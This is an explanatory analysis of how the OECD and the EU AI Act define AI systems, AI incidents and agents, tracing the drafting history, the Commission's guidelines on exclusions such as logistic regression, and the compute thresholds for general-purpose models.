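The Working Party was also trying to define what it means for an AI system to cause harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so it includes near misses. The paper also defines a serious incident, which involves death or other serious harm, and an AI disaster, which disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

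The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reports that experts and policymakers deliberated on these definitions for over 18 months. They had compared more than 30 existing frameworks, from product standards to financial rules. They did not agree on how bad a serious incident has to be. Perset and Aranda call the assessment of seriousness "highly context-dependent" and leave each jurisdiction free to define it differently. The shared vocabulary therefore lets readers compare the kinds of harm that countries report, but the countries' counts of serious incidents may not be comparable.

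Elections show how this flexibility works. Some countries regard elections as critical infrastructure, so an AI system that disrupts voting causes harm to infrastructure there, while in other countries it causes harm to communities. The category affects whether the incident counts as serious, because disruption of infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible", whereas harm to communities only has to be serious. If officials could repeat the vote a month later, the disruption might be a serious incident in countries that treat it as harm to communities and an ordinary incident in countries that treat elections as infrastructure.

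Perset and Aranda drew on the EU AI Act's proposed definition of a "serious incident" for the OECD's version, and they state that the two align. The definitions share a structure and several phrases, but their scope differs in ways that could affect what a company has to report. The EU version, as the European Parliament adopted it in March 2024, starts from an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". The OECD version also covers development, so a company that infringes copyright while training a model can cause an incident before anyone uses the model. The EU text does not mention intellectual property or harm to communities.

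The EU definition of a serious incident is broader than the OECD's on fundamental rights. It covers any infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect those rights, while the OECD definition requires a serious violation or breach. If a recruitment system unlawfully disadvantaged one applicant and the regulator regarded the breach as minor, it would be an ordinary incident under the OECD definition but could be a serious incident under the Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, so a provider that followed the OECD paper could fail to file a required report.

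All these terms depend on what counts as an AI system, so they share that definition's uncertainty. If the two banks with identical decision trees wrongly refuse the same number of loans, a strict reader might record AI incidents at only one of them. This does little harm as long as the definitions are used for research. The OECD uses them for a monitor that collects incidents from public sources. According to White & Case's *AI Watch*, it also published a policy paper on a common reporting framework in February 2025. The inconsistency would matter more if governments began using the counts to compare companies or impose penalties.

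### AI agents

When AI agents became widespread, the OECD kept its 2023 definition of an AI system and described agents in terms of it. Its February 2026 paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares existing definitions of agents with the elements of the 2023 definition. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that delegations from 16 countries contributed to the paper, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and that more than 190 experts attended a workshop on it. All 18 sources the paper reviewed mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or input. Inference appears often, though many sources leave it implicit.

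The paper separates two terms that companies tend to use interchangeably. As the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarises it, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach a goal. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over extended periods with little supervision. The word "generally" leaves room for systems that fit only part of this description, such as a single agent that works on a program for three days with little supervision, or two simple agents that co-ordinate by exchanging one message. The paper sets no threshold for duration or supervision.

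The paper is more exact about autonomy, and distinguishes four levels by what a human has to do. At the lowest level, the system only recommends and the human decides whether to act. At the next, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. Above that, it acts unless a human stops it, and at the highest level it acts without human involvement. A legislator could more easily attach different duties to these levels than to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which involves forming goals and reasoning about them over the long term. Its example of autonomy without agency is a thermostat, so a definition of AI that excludes thermostats has to do so for some reason other than a lack of autonomy.

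*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) is more critical. It compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including the OECD and G7 principles, with the designs of six leading developers, and identifies technical inaccuracies in every definition of agentic AI it examines. The OECD's later work has concentrated on practice. *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with organisations that develop or use such systems, and *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) examines how organisations say they govern them.

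Agents are better evidence than language models that the definition is adaptable, because the OECD applied it to them without changing it. But this was not a hard test, because today's agents mostly run on language models, which were already clear cases, and no company gained or lost anything from the classification. A harder question is whether a group of co-ordinated agents from different suppliers is one AI system or several. The definition of an incident avoids this question by referring to "one or more" systems, but a law that makes one provider responsible for each system would need an answer.

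### When laws adopt the definition

The OECD's open boundary is defensible because little was at stake, and a sharper one would hardly have been worth a longer negotiation. The definition applies only "for the purpose of this Recommendation", and the OECD expects governments to do their best to follow the principles, which are general. For example, they call for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". If a thermostat counts as an AI system, its maker could probably meet that standard with a page in the manual. The OECD adds in *What is AI?* that although a simple system can still carry risk, showing that it is safe may also be simpler.

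That defence is weaker if the members expected legislators to copy the text, and there are signs that they expected this. They changed "real" to "physical" partly to match other international processes, and they finished the revision while the EU was still negotiating its Act. By April 2024 the OECD was telling its ministers that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention had adopted the updated definition, which it presented as evidence of the Recommendation's influence. The OECD wanted a common definition across jurisdictions, which only helps if laws use it.

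The legislators bear some of the responsibility, since the OECD had warned that a specific use of the definition might need narrower criteria. The EU did limit the effects of a broad definition by attaching most of the Act's duties to particular uses of AI. This works well for harmless systems such as spam filters, but it does not help with boundary cases in uses the Act treats as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. The bank whose software derived its decision tree from repayment records may have to meet the Act's requirements, while the bank whose loan officer wrote the same tree by hand can argue that it has no AI system. A court deciding between them will be interpreting an EU regulation, and a memorandum from an OECD committee does not bind it.

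## The EU's move from a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

The EU first tried to distinguish AI from other software by listing the techniques that count as AI. It later dropped the list and adopted most of the OECD's wording, which diplomats had written to reach consensus. EU legislators did not need consensus, because they could outvote objectors. A qualified majority is enough in the Council, and Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

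### The Commission's list of techniques

The European Commission drafts EU laws, which Parliament and the Council then amend. Its proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as "software" that was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for human-defined objectives. *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act* (Boone, 2023) reproduces the list, which had three parts. The first was machine learning. The second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write from specialists' knowledge. The third was statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

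The Commission meant to leave out conventional software, but the third part made this difficult because ordinary programs routinely use statistics and search. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, observed in its November 2021 article *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope* that even a spreadsheet with a statistical formula could qualify as AI.

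The article also discusses an algorithm, developed by Austria's public employment agency, the AMS, that makes a good test of each later draft. It gave unemployed people an "employability score", which the agency would use to decide who could have professional training. The score combined about a dozen weighted variables, including gender, age and nationality, and it discriminated against women. In use, the algorithm only applied fixed weights, as a set of rules might, but the weights came from a statistical regression on historical data, which put the algorithm within the third part of Annex I. A Commission spokesperson gave AlgorithmWatch no final opinion, but said that the weights were not human-made and that the tool therefore fell under the definition. This is hard to reconcile with another explanation from the Commission's press office, that software is AI when "a mathematical or algorithmic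 specification is intractable", because anyone with the weights could write out the Austrian score as a sum.

If officials had chosen the same weights themselves, every job seeker would have received the same score, but the system would have been AI only if it counted as an expert system. Annex I listed expert systems, yet in the summer of 2021 Commission staff told public-sector operators that AI meant only systems in which humans did not influence the rules. On that reading, the software that calculates French welfare payments was not AI either, because its millions of lines of old code carry out human-made rules. AlgorithmWatch had found that the software could automatically create debts that recipients did not owe.

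### Why both legislators removed the annex

The Commission could have added techniques to Annex I by itself, through "delegated acts", if they resembled those already on the list. Boone notes that this would have helped the Act keep up with technology, but would also have let the Commission change what the Act covered without a legislative debate. The EU treaties allow such delegation only for the "non-essential" elements of a law. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of comments from 17 governments, Denmark doubted that the definition of AI could be non-essential and asked for an opinion from the Council's lawyers. The Netherlands asked for member states to have more say over changes to the annex. Both co-legislators eventually moved the definition into the body of the Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained in May 2023 that the legislators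 did not want such a fundamental part of the law to change "with a stroke of a pen".

Governments also objected to the contents of the list. Austria thought it would turn almost any modern software into AI, and Estonia said it included "much that is considered just IT". Portugal pointed out that the definition was circular, since it explained AI by a list of AI techniques without saying what made a technique AI. Slovakia doubted that any true AI system relied only on the statistical techniques in the third part. Listing techniques in an annex did not make the definition precise, because one of the entries, "statistical approaches", was very broad.

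Some governments also worried about their own software. Belgium mentioned search tools that its police already used, and could not tell which of its Immigration Office's systems the Act would cover. Sweden feared that simple information systems with fixed, human-made algorithms would become high-risk AI when the police used them. These concerns about a broad definition may be reasonable, but they also show that the governments deciding the Act's scope would themselves have duties under it.

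Another objection was that a developer could avoid the definition by using a technique that was not on the list. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, finds this argument in several responses to the Commission's public consultation. A definition based on what a system does is harder to avoid in this way.

### The Council chooses "infers"

EU governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the chair drafts the compromises. Slovenia held the chair in late 2021. On 22 November, AlgorithmWatch received a Slovenian document that would have limited the Act to "learning systems". AlgorithmWatch concluded that the Act would then not cover even the Austrian score.

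The text that Slovenia circulated a week later was less narrow. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), an AI system had to infer how to achieve human-defined objectives "through learning, reasoning or modelling". A regression produces a statistical model, so the Austrian score had a good chance of still being covered. Whether it was covered still depended on which meaning of "infer" applied, because the analysts' software had derived the weights beforehand and the finished tool only added them up. Slovenia kept Annex I and the Commission's power to change it, but required the Commission to assess every two years whether it needed changing.

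The Council deleted the annex in its negotiating position of December 2022, adopted under a Czech presidency. An AI system now had to operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives "using machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The definition no longer named the third part of the list, but Trincado Castán shows that the Council had moved that part's contents into two new recitals, which listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation under the two remaining approaches. A regression that estimates someone's chance of finding a job is usually logistic, so the Austrian score was probably still covered. Czechia had wanted to exclude statistical models such as regressions when it was an ordinary delegation in 2021, but the compromise it produced as chair included them.

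The Council's recitals also excluded any system that uses "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This excluded the version of the Austrian score in which officials chose the weights. Denmark had asked for a similar recital on "codified rules" a year earlier.

### Parliament turns to the OECD

The disagreement in Parliament was more political. According to *EU Adopts OECD Definition for AI in AI Act* (2023), the conservative European People's Party wanted the definition to cover only machine learning, while members on the left and in the centre wanted it to cover automated decision-making more generally. The Legal Affairs Committee had already proposed a narrow definition in a draft opinion of March 2022.

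In March 2023 Parliament's negotiators instead agreed on wording close to the OECD's 2019 definition, and the full Parliament adopted it in June. The adopted text described a machine-based system with "varying levels of autonomy" that can generate outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives", and did not mention techniques or inference. In a recital, Parliament justified aligning the definition with the work of international organisations on grounds of legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance. Harmonisation and wide acceptance are convincing reasons, but the 2019 wording did little for legal certainty, since it excluded hardly any software. The wording may also have been easier to agree on because neither political camp had written it.

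Both versions of the Austrian score meet this definition if calculating a score without human help counts as autonomy. Parliament described learning, reasoning and modelling as key characteristics of AI in its recital, which is a reason to exclude the version whose weights officials chose. But Parliament left these characteristics out of the definition, and Trincado Castán doubts that the text could separate AI from simple software. A few months after the release of ChatGPT, Parliament also removed "content" from the list of outputs, explaining in the recital that content is a kind of prediction.

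### Who borrowed from whom

The OECD was revising its definition at the time, and IAPP reported that Parliament had tried to anticipate the new wording. The OECD adopted the revision on 8 November 2023. Karathanasis notes that the EU's negotiations were then stuck on the rules for foundation models. On 10 November, IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) relayed a press report that the new wording would inform the Act. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December, and its definition closely followed the OECD's.

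Much of the OECD's new wording had already appeared in EU drafts. As Trincado Castán points out, the Commission had listed "content" as an output in 2021, the Council had introduced the ability to infer, and Parliament had referred to "explicit or implicit" objectives and "physical" environments. That the EU drafts were published first does not necessarily mean the OECD took all of this from them. The OECD's working party had started on the revision four months before Parliament's negotiators agreed on their text, and the negotiators were trying to match the OECD's revised definition.

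The two organisations also shared an adviser. Karathanasis credits the new OECD definition to Stuart Russell. Russell's research centre at Berkeley had explained implicit objectives to the Commission in its 2021 comments on the draft Act.

"Infers" probably came from the OECD. In its 2021 comments, Portugal quoted the OECD experts' longer description, which mentions "machine and/or human-based data and inputs" and "model inference". A few weeks later, the Slovenian text repeated the first phrase word for word and introduced the verb "infer" directly after it. Slovenia may have found the phrase in Portugal's comments or in the OECD's own documents. Either way, the idea seems to have passed from the OECD's experts to the Council of the EU and then back to the OECD, whose member states had left it out of their 2019 definition. The EU then adopted it again in the final Act. Trincado Castán found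 no explanation of the word in the Council's recitals or in the documents accompanying its drafts.

This exchange was easy because 22 of the EU's 27 member states belonged to the OECD. The other five member states and Parliament had no vote on the OECD's wording. The United States and Japan could each have blocked it. Parliament and the Council had removed Annex I so that nobody could change the definition without them, but they then took most of the replacement from the OECD. They voted on that replacement, however, and a later OECD revision cannot change the Act.

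### Article 3(1) and Recital 12

The main difference between Article 3(1) of the Act and the OECD's definition concerns autonomy. Under the Act, a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase that the OECD had just dropped as misleading. Read literally, that phrase would exclude any system whose autonomy never changes, which nobody can have intended. More plausibly, the Act requires some autonomy, whereas the OECD's definition states only that systems vary in how autonomous they are. Neither text requires adaptiveness, since the Act states only that a system "may" exhibit it.

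The negotiators put most of the remaining detail into Recital 12, which was Recital 6 in the drafts. It describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, without setting a minimum. It covers both meanings of "infer", so a system can qualify by producing outputs or by deriving a model from data. It names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, so the first two parts of the Commission's list remain there. Trincado Castán reads them as examples, because the recital uses the word "include". The recital also keeps the Council's exclusion of systems based on rules defined only by humans.

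How each text treats two versions of the Austrian score

| Text | Weights from a regression | Weights chosen by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | In, as a statistical approach | In only as an expert system |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Probably in, as modelling | In only if applying the weights is "reasoning" |
| Council, December 2022 | Probably in, as machine learning | Out, under a recital |
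| Parliament, June 2023 | In, if it has any autonomy | In under the article, doubtful under the recital |
| Final Act, 2024 | Probably in, as a model derived from data | Out, under Recital 12 |

The real Austrian algorithm was therefore probably covered throughout, unless the Council had limited the Act to "learning systems". The version with weights chosen by officials is much less certain to be covered, although it would treat job seekers in exactly the same way.

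### From voluntary principles to fines

Under the final Act, a system that a public agency uses to score job seekers for access to training would probably be high-risk. Its supplier would have to manage risks, check data quality and keep technical documentation, but only if the system meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Boone gives the highest fine in the Commission's proposal as €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The final Act raised this to €35 million or 7 per cent for prohibited practices, and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most high-risk duties.

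A government that follows the OECD's principles can leave a borderline system undecided, but a company needs to know whether the AI Act covers such a system before selling it in the EU. The EU supplied some of the criteria that the OECD had left to users, but it put them in a recital. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The word "infers" in Article 3(1) is broad enough to include producing a score from a job seeker's details. If a court read it that way, the Act might cover the version that uses rules written by officials, despite Recital 12's exclusion of human-made rules.

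Two parts of Recital 12 are also hard to reconcile. It excludes systems based on rules that only humans have defined, but it accepts systems that infer from "encoded knowledge", and an expert system's encoded knowledge usually consists of rules that humans have defined. If the officials had based their weights on interviews with experienced caseworkers, the supplier could cite the exclusion to argue that the system isn't covered, while a job seeker could argue that it is covered because the score draws on encoded knowledge.

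Trincado Castán defends a definition based on the characteristics of AI rather than on its risks. Most of the Act's duties depend on how AI is used, and other EU laws can share the definition. This is a good answer to the worry that the definition is too broad, but it does not help people who suffer the same harm from software the definition excludes, such as French welfare recipients with false debts. The exclusion may even encourage such software. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told AlgorithmWatch in 2021 that defining AI as machine learning might push companies towards expert systems.

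Copying the OECD's definition into law also makes the definition harder to update. The US Congress put a version of it into a statute in 2020, with "human-defined objectives" and without "content", and an executive order issued on 30 October 2023 relied on that version. The OECD revised its text nine days later, but the statute stayed the same. The EU was luckier with its timing, but it too would have to amend its law to follow another revision. Under the Commission's proposal, a delegated act could have added a new technique much faster.

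In December 2022, the Council agreed on a definition that named specific approaches and explicitly required inference. It gave up the named approaches in its negotiations with Parliament, even though under majority voting no single government could have forced this concession. The EU accepted the less precise text mainly because it wanted to use the same definition as its partners, and it left the Commission to explain in guidelines which systems the definition covers.

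## Applying the EU definition, and using numbers instead

Companies apply the EU's definition of an AI system first, and they don't need anyone's approval to conclude that a product falls outside the AI Act. A national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale comply with EU law, may later disagree. Its decision binds the company unless a court overturns it, but authorities in other member states can decide differently. A national court that is unsure what the definition means can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and courts and authorities throughout the EU have to follow its answer.

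Article 96 of the Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the definition, and these have the least legal force. The European Commission accepts in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) that they are not binding and that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. It published them in February 2025, within days of the definition taking effect, and formally adopted them on 29 July. It wants them to "evolve over time", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on AI definitions under act* (2025). Parliament and the Council had rejected a definition that the Commission could change by delegated act, but the Commission can revise its guidelines without either's approval.

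### The seven elements

The Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements. Most of them exclude very little.

How the Commission reads each element

| Element | Reading in the guidelines | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | Almost nothing |
| Autonomy | Can produce an output that no human specified exactly, even from data typed in by hand | Fully manual systems |
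| Adaptiveness | Optional | Nothing |
| Objectives | Written in the code, or deducible from behaviour | Nothing named |
| Inference | Works out how to generate outputs through AI techniques | Ordinary software and four further groups |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Nothing named |
| Influence | Actively affects physical objects or digital spaces | Passive systems |

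Linklaters' *Guidance on "AI systems"*, a law firm's commentary, objects that autonomy in this sense hardly distinguishes AI, because most programs run without human help once written. The definition therefore has to rely almost entirely on inference to separate AI from other software. The Commission accepts both of the OECD's meanings of "infer" but puts more weight on the building phase. It reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to that phase, so an ordinary thermostat does not qualify.

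A system that people build by hand can still meet the definition. The guidelines count logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI techniques, citing early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied. Linklaters points out that all computer programs use logic, and complains that the Commission does not explain what "logic-based" means. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) applies the inference requirement to real examples and also finds it vague and ambiguous.

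### The four excluded groups

The Commission then describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

The first group contains systems that improve mathematical optimisation. One example is a weather simulation that runs faster because machine learning approximates the behaviour of clouds. Another is software that predicts network traffic to allocate a satellite's bandwidth. Both use machine learning, which the guidelines elsewhere treat as the leading AI technique. Linklaters finds the exclusion odd because many AI tools only solve optimisation problems.

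Basic data processing is the least controversial group. It includes database searches, ordinary spreadsheets and dashboards that display sales figures without recommending anything. Anyone who follows the guidelines no longer needs to worry that a spreadsheet with a statistical formula might count as AI.

The Commission also excludes systems based on classical heuristics, or rules of thumb. Its example is a chess program that looks ahead assuming each player will choose the best move, and scores the resulting positions with a formula, without learning from data. Deep Blue worked broadly in this way, and the OECD counts it as an AI system. The Commission cites the OECD's memorandum in its guidelines, but the two organisations disagree about whether this kind of program is AI, even though their definitions are worded nearly the same.

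The last group is simple prediction systems, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. The Commission excludes any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match, even if it uses machine learning. To apply this test, an authority might have to build the simpler system and compare the results. The same program could also be an AI system in one market and not in another, depending on how predictable the customers are.

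Data Protection Report, a legal blog, found no obvious logic behind these examples. It suggests that the Commission is separating basic rules from complex ones, whoever wrote them, but notes that the guidelines draw no clear line between basic and advanced methods. The Commission warns that no exhaustive list is possible and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically.

### A credit score computed by logistic regression

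The most disputed exclusion concerns logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose that a bank has records of past loans and wants to predict whether a new customer will fail to repay. Its software searches for the weights that best fit the records and, in this invented example, arrives at:

z = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.04 × (yearly income in thousands of euros)

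probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an applicant with two missed payments and an income of €20,000, z is −2 + 1.6 − 0.8 = −1.2, which gives a probability of about 23 per cent. For an applicant with no missed payments and an income of €40,000, z is −3.6 and the probability is about 3 per cent. If the bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent, the first applicant gets no loan. Once the software has found the weights, a clerk could calculate the same scores with a pocket calculator.

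Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the Act, so the bank will have the duties for that use if the score comes from an AI system. Recital 12 suggests that it does, because the recital treats deriving a model from data as inference, and the software derived the score's weights from past loans.

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines, by contrast, excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and gives "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples. The European Commission concedes that these models can infer but holds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It adds that one sign of this could be that a system has been "used in consolidated manner for many years".

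The sentence could mean either that regressions are among the excluded systems or that regression is one of the traditional methods the excluded systems speed up. On the second reading, the bank's score is not excluded, because it is the result of a regression and does not speed one up. The weather and satellite examples that follow fit the second reading, but the remark about many years of use fits the first.

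The day after the guidelines appeared, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the Act covers some uses of regression. ICCL accepts that regression is out of scope when it serves mathematical optimisation. But paragraph 45 of the guidelines contrasts adjustments that make a system run faster with adjustments to its "decision making models". A regression that helps decide whether somebody qualifies for public assistance belongs to the second kind, so ICCL concludes that the Act covers it.

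ICCL also argues that the Commission contradicts Recital 12, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing because it makes "learning, reasoning or modelling" possible. In ICCL's view, any one of these three should be enough, and a regression is a model, so the Commission is wrong to treat a system that infers as mere data processing. ICCL calls the reference to many years of use "bizarre" because the age of a method should be irrelevant.

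ICCL has the better case on the text, because the recital is part of the Act's published text and the guidelines are only the Commission's opinion of it. The Commission has a practical reason to resist. If deriving any model from data were enough, a shop that fitted a trend line to its sales would have an AI system. But that would be harmless, because the Act imposes hardly any duties on a shop's stock forecasts. The test of long use could do more damage. Today's neural networks will one day have been in use for many years too, so the definition would gradually stop covering techniques as they became common. When the Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July, it kept the passages that ICCL had criticised.

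Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission had left out logistic regression "as requested by the financial sectors, most notably banks". This does not prove that the request caused the exclusion, but banks had an obvious interest in it. Data Protection Report points out that lenders commonly use regression for credit scoring and that insurers use it for life and health policies. It said the exclusion could be "hugely impactful", but warned that authorities and courts might not follow it.

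Four credit tools under the guidelines

| Tool | Argument that it is an AI system | Argument that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on repayment records | It uses machine learning | None that is plausible |
| Decision tree that software derived from the records | It uses machine learning | A basic statistical rule might perform as well |
| The same tree, written by a loan officer | It is an expert system with encoded knowledge | It follows fixed rules that a human programmed |
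| Logistic regression | It derives a model from data and supports decisions about people | Paragraph 42 names the method |

The exclusion also matters for the Austrian employability score, which the final Act probably covers. If the score came from a logistic regression, a supplier could now cite paragraph 42 to argue that it is not AI. The version with weights chosen by officials probably already fell outside the Act, so the guidelines would at least treat the two versions alike, but by excluding both.

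Linklaters doubts that such disputes matter much in practice, because highly regulated uses need sophisticated technology that will often clearly be AI. That may be true of facial recognition, but it is less convincing for credit scoring, where simple formulas are common and the use is still high-risk.

Other laws give some protection to people scored by a formula. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice considered a German agency that calculated credit scores and left lending decisions to banks. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains that the Court treated calculating the score as an automated decision under data protection law if the bank "draws strongly on" it. That rule applies whether or not the score comes from AI. It gives individuals rights over decisions about them, whereas the AI Act would require the supplier to test and document the system before selling it.

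### Courts and authorities so far

As of early December 2026, no court or authority appears to have ruled on the meaning of Article 3(1). In May, Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) identified two references to the Court of Justice as the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI. Smith thought neither could succeed yet on the basis of that article.

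Both references came from the Sofia District Court. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) records that the first arrived in November 2024, in a dispute between the company Yettel Bulgaria and an individual. The Court of Justice dismissed another reference from the same dispute in December 2025 because it contained too little information, according to the Official Journal's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). That notice does not mention the AI Act.

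The other case concerns the definition more directly. In a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, a court expert used software to prepare a report on which the judges would rely. The software simulates a road accident from data that the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia court asks whether a "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". A high-risk AI system must first be an AI system, and a simulation based on the laws of motion might not be one. The Court of Justice could therefore discuss the definition in Article 3(1), but it could also answer without doing so. EU Law Radar expects the argument to be about whether an expert's software assists "a judicial authority", as the Act requires for this category. The Sofia court also asks whether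 it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not apply yet. If it may not, the Court of Justice would not interpret them in this case.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act for the first time in July 2026, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged, although it added definitions of small and medium-sized companies and of slightly larger "small mid-caps", and rewrote the definition of a "safety component".

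That last definition helps determine which AI systems in products are high-risk. Legislators thought the old version was unclear and risked covering too much. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that stops a saw when it detects a hand near the blade would qualify, while software that only improves the saw's energy use would not. A component without a safety function still counts if its failure would endanger people or property. The change came two years after the Act entered into force, which suggests that EU legislators can fix a definition fairly quickly when they agree on what is wrong with it.

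They also added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The original definition already covered such "nudification" apps, since they are AI systems that generate content. But the definition only determines which systems the Act covers, and the Act had no specific ban on these apps.

The legislators also softened a duty that applied to all AI systems. Companies that provide or use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A broad definition makes a duty more expensive to meet when the duty covers every AI system, however harmless, so weakening the duty was an alternative to narrowing the definition.

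The most important change was to delay the duties for high-risk uses, such as credit assessment and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

The lack of rulings on Article 3(1) is therefore weak evidence that the definition works. The bank with the logistic regression has no high-risk duties yet, so neither the bank nor an authority has much reason to dispute whether the score is AI. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but Data Protection Report advises companies to concentrate on whether the practice itself is banned, because it probably raises risks under other laws even if the software is not AI.

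Some disputes may never arise, because a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the high-risk duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them as long as its design remains unchanged, although public authorities have less freedom. The Omnibus extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model. A bank that introduces its scoring model in 2027 and never significantly changes it may therefore avoid the duties without arguing about regression.

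The Omnibus also changed who will decide some borderline cases. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. The Commission can therefore apply its own guidelines to chatbots, which are clearly AI systems, but national authorities will decide most of the doubtful cases about credit scores.

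### General-purpose models and the 10^25 presumption

The Act uses a number for its rules on large AI models. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. This definition is as vague as the one in Article 3(1), since the Act does not define how much generality is significant. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, among other duties.

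Providers have stricter duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market or spread widely through the products built on them. They must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

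Regulators would find this difficult to measure directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

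The Commission later proposed a second figure to clarify what makes a model general-purpose. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) summarises the test as training with more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. This figure appears only in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), so it does not bind a court as Article 51 does. It is also only indicative, because a model above it that can only transcribe speech would still lack the generality the Act requires.

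These guidelines may have more practical influence than those on AI systems, even though neither set is binding. The Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and Freshfields expects it to base that enforcement on its guidelines (*EU AI Act unpacked 27*).

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate where it stands. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, and each token. Two of these produce the model's prediction and four work out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

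6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is 63 times the guideline figure but only 63 per cent of the figure in Article 51. The developer would have the general duties but not the stricter ones, unless the Commission designated the model.

Estimated training compute for invented models

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^22 | Just below the general-purpose figure |
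| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| 70 billion | 25 trillion | 1.05 × 10^25 | Presumed high-impact |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed high-impact |

### Enforcing a number

A developer can do this calculation before training begins, and a regulator can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. Neither has to decide what "infer" means. A model above the threshold is presumed dangerous, so the company has to explain why it is harmless, and the Commission does not have to start by proving the danger.

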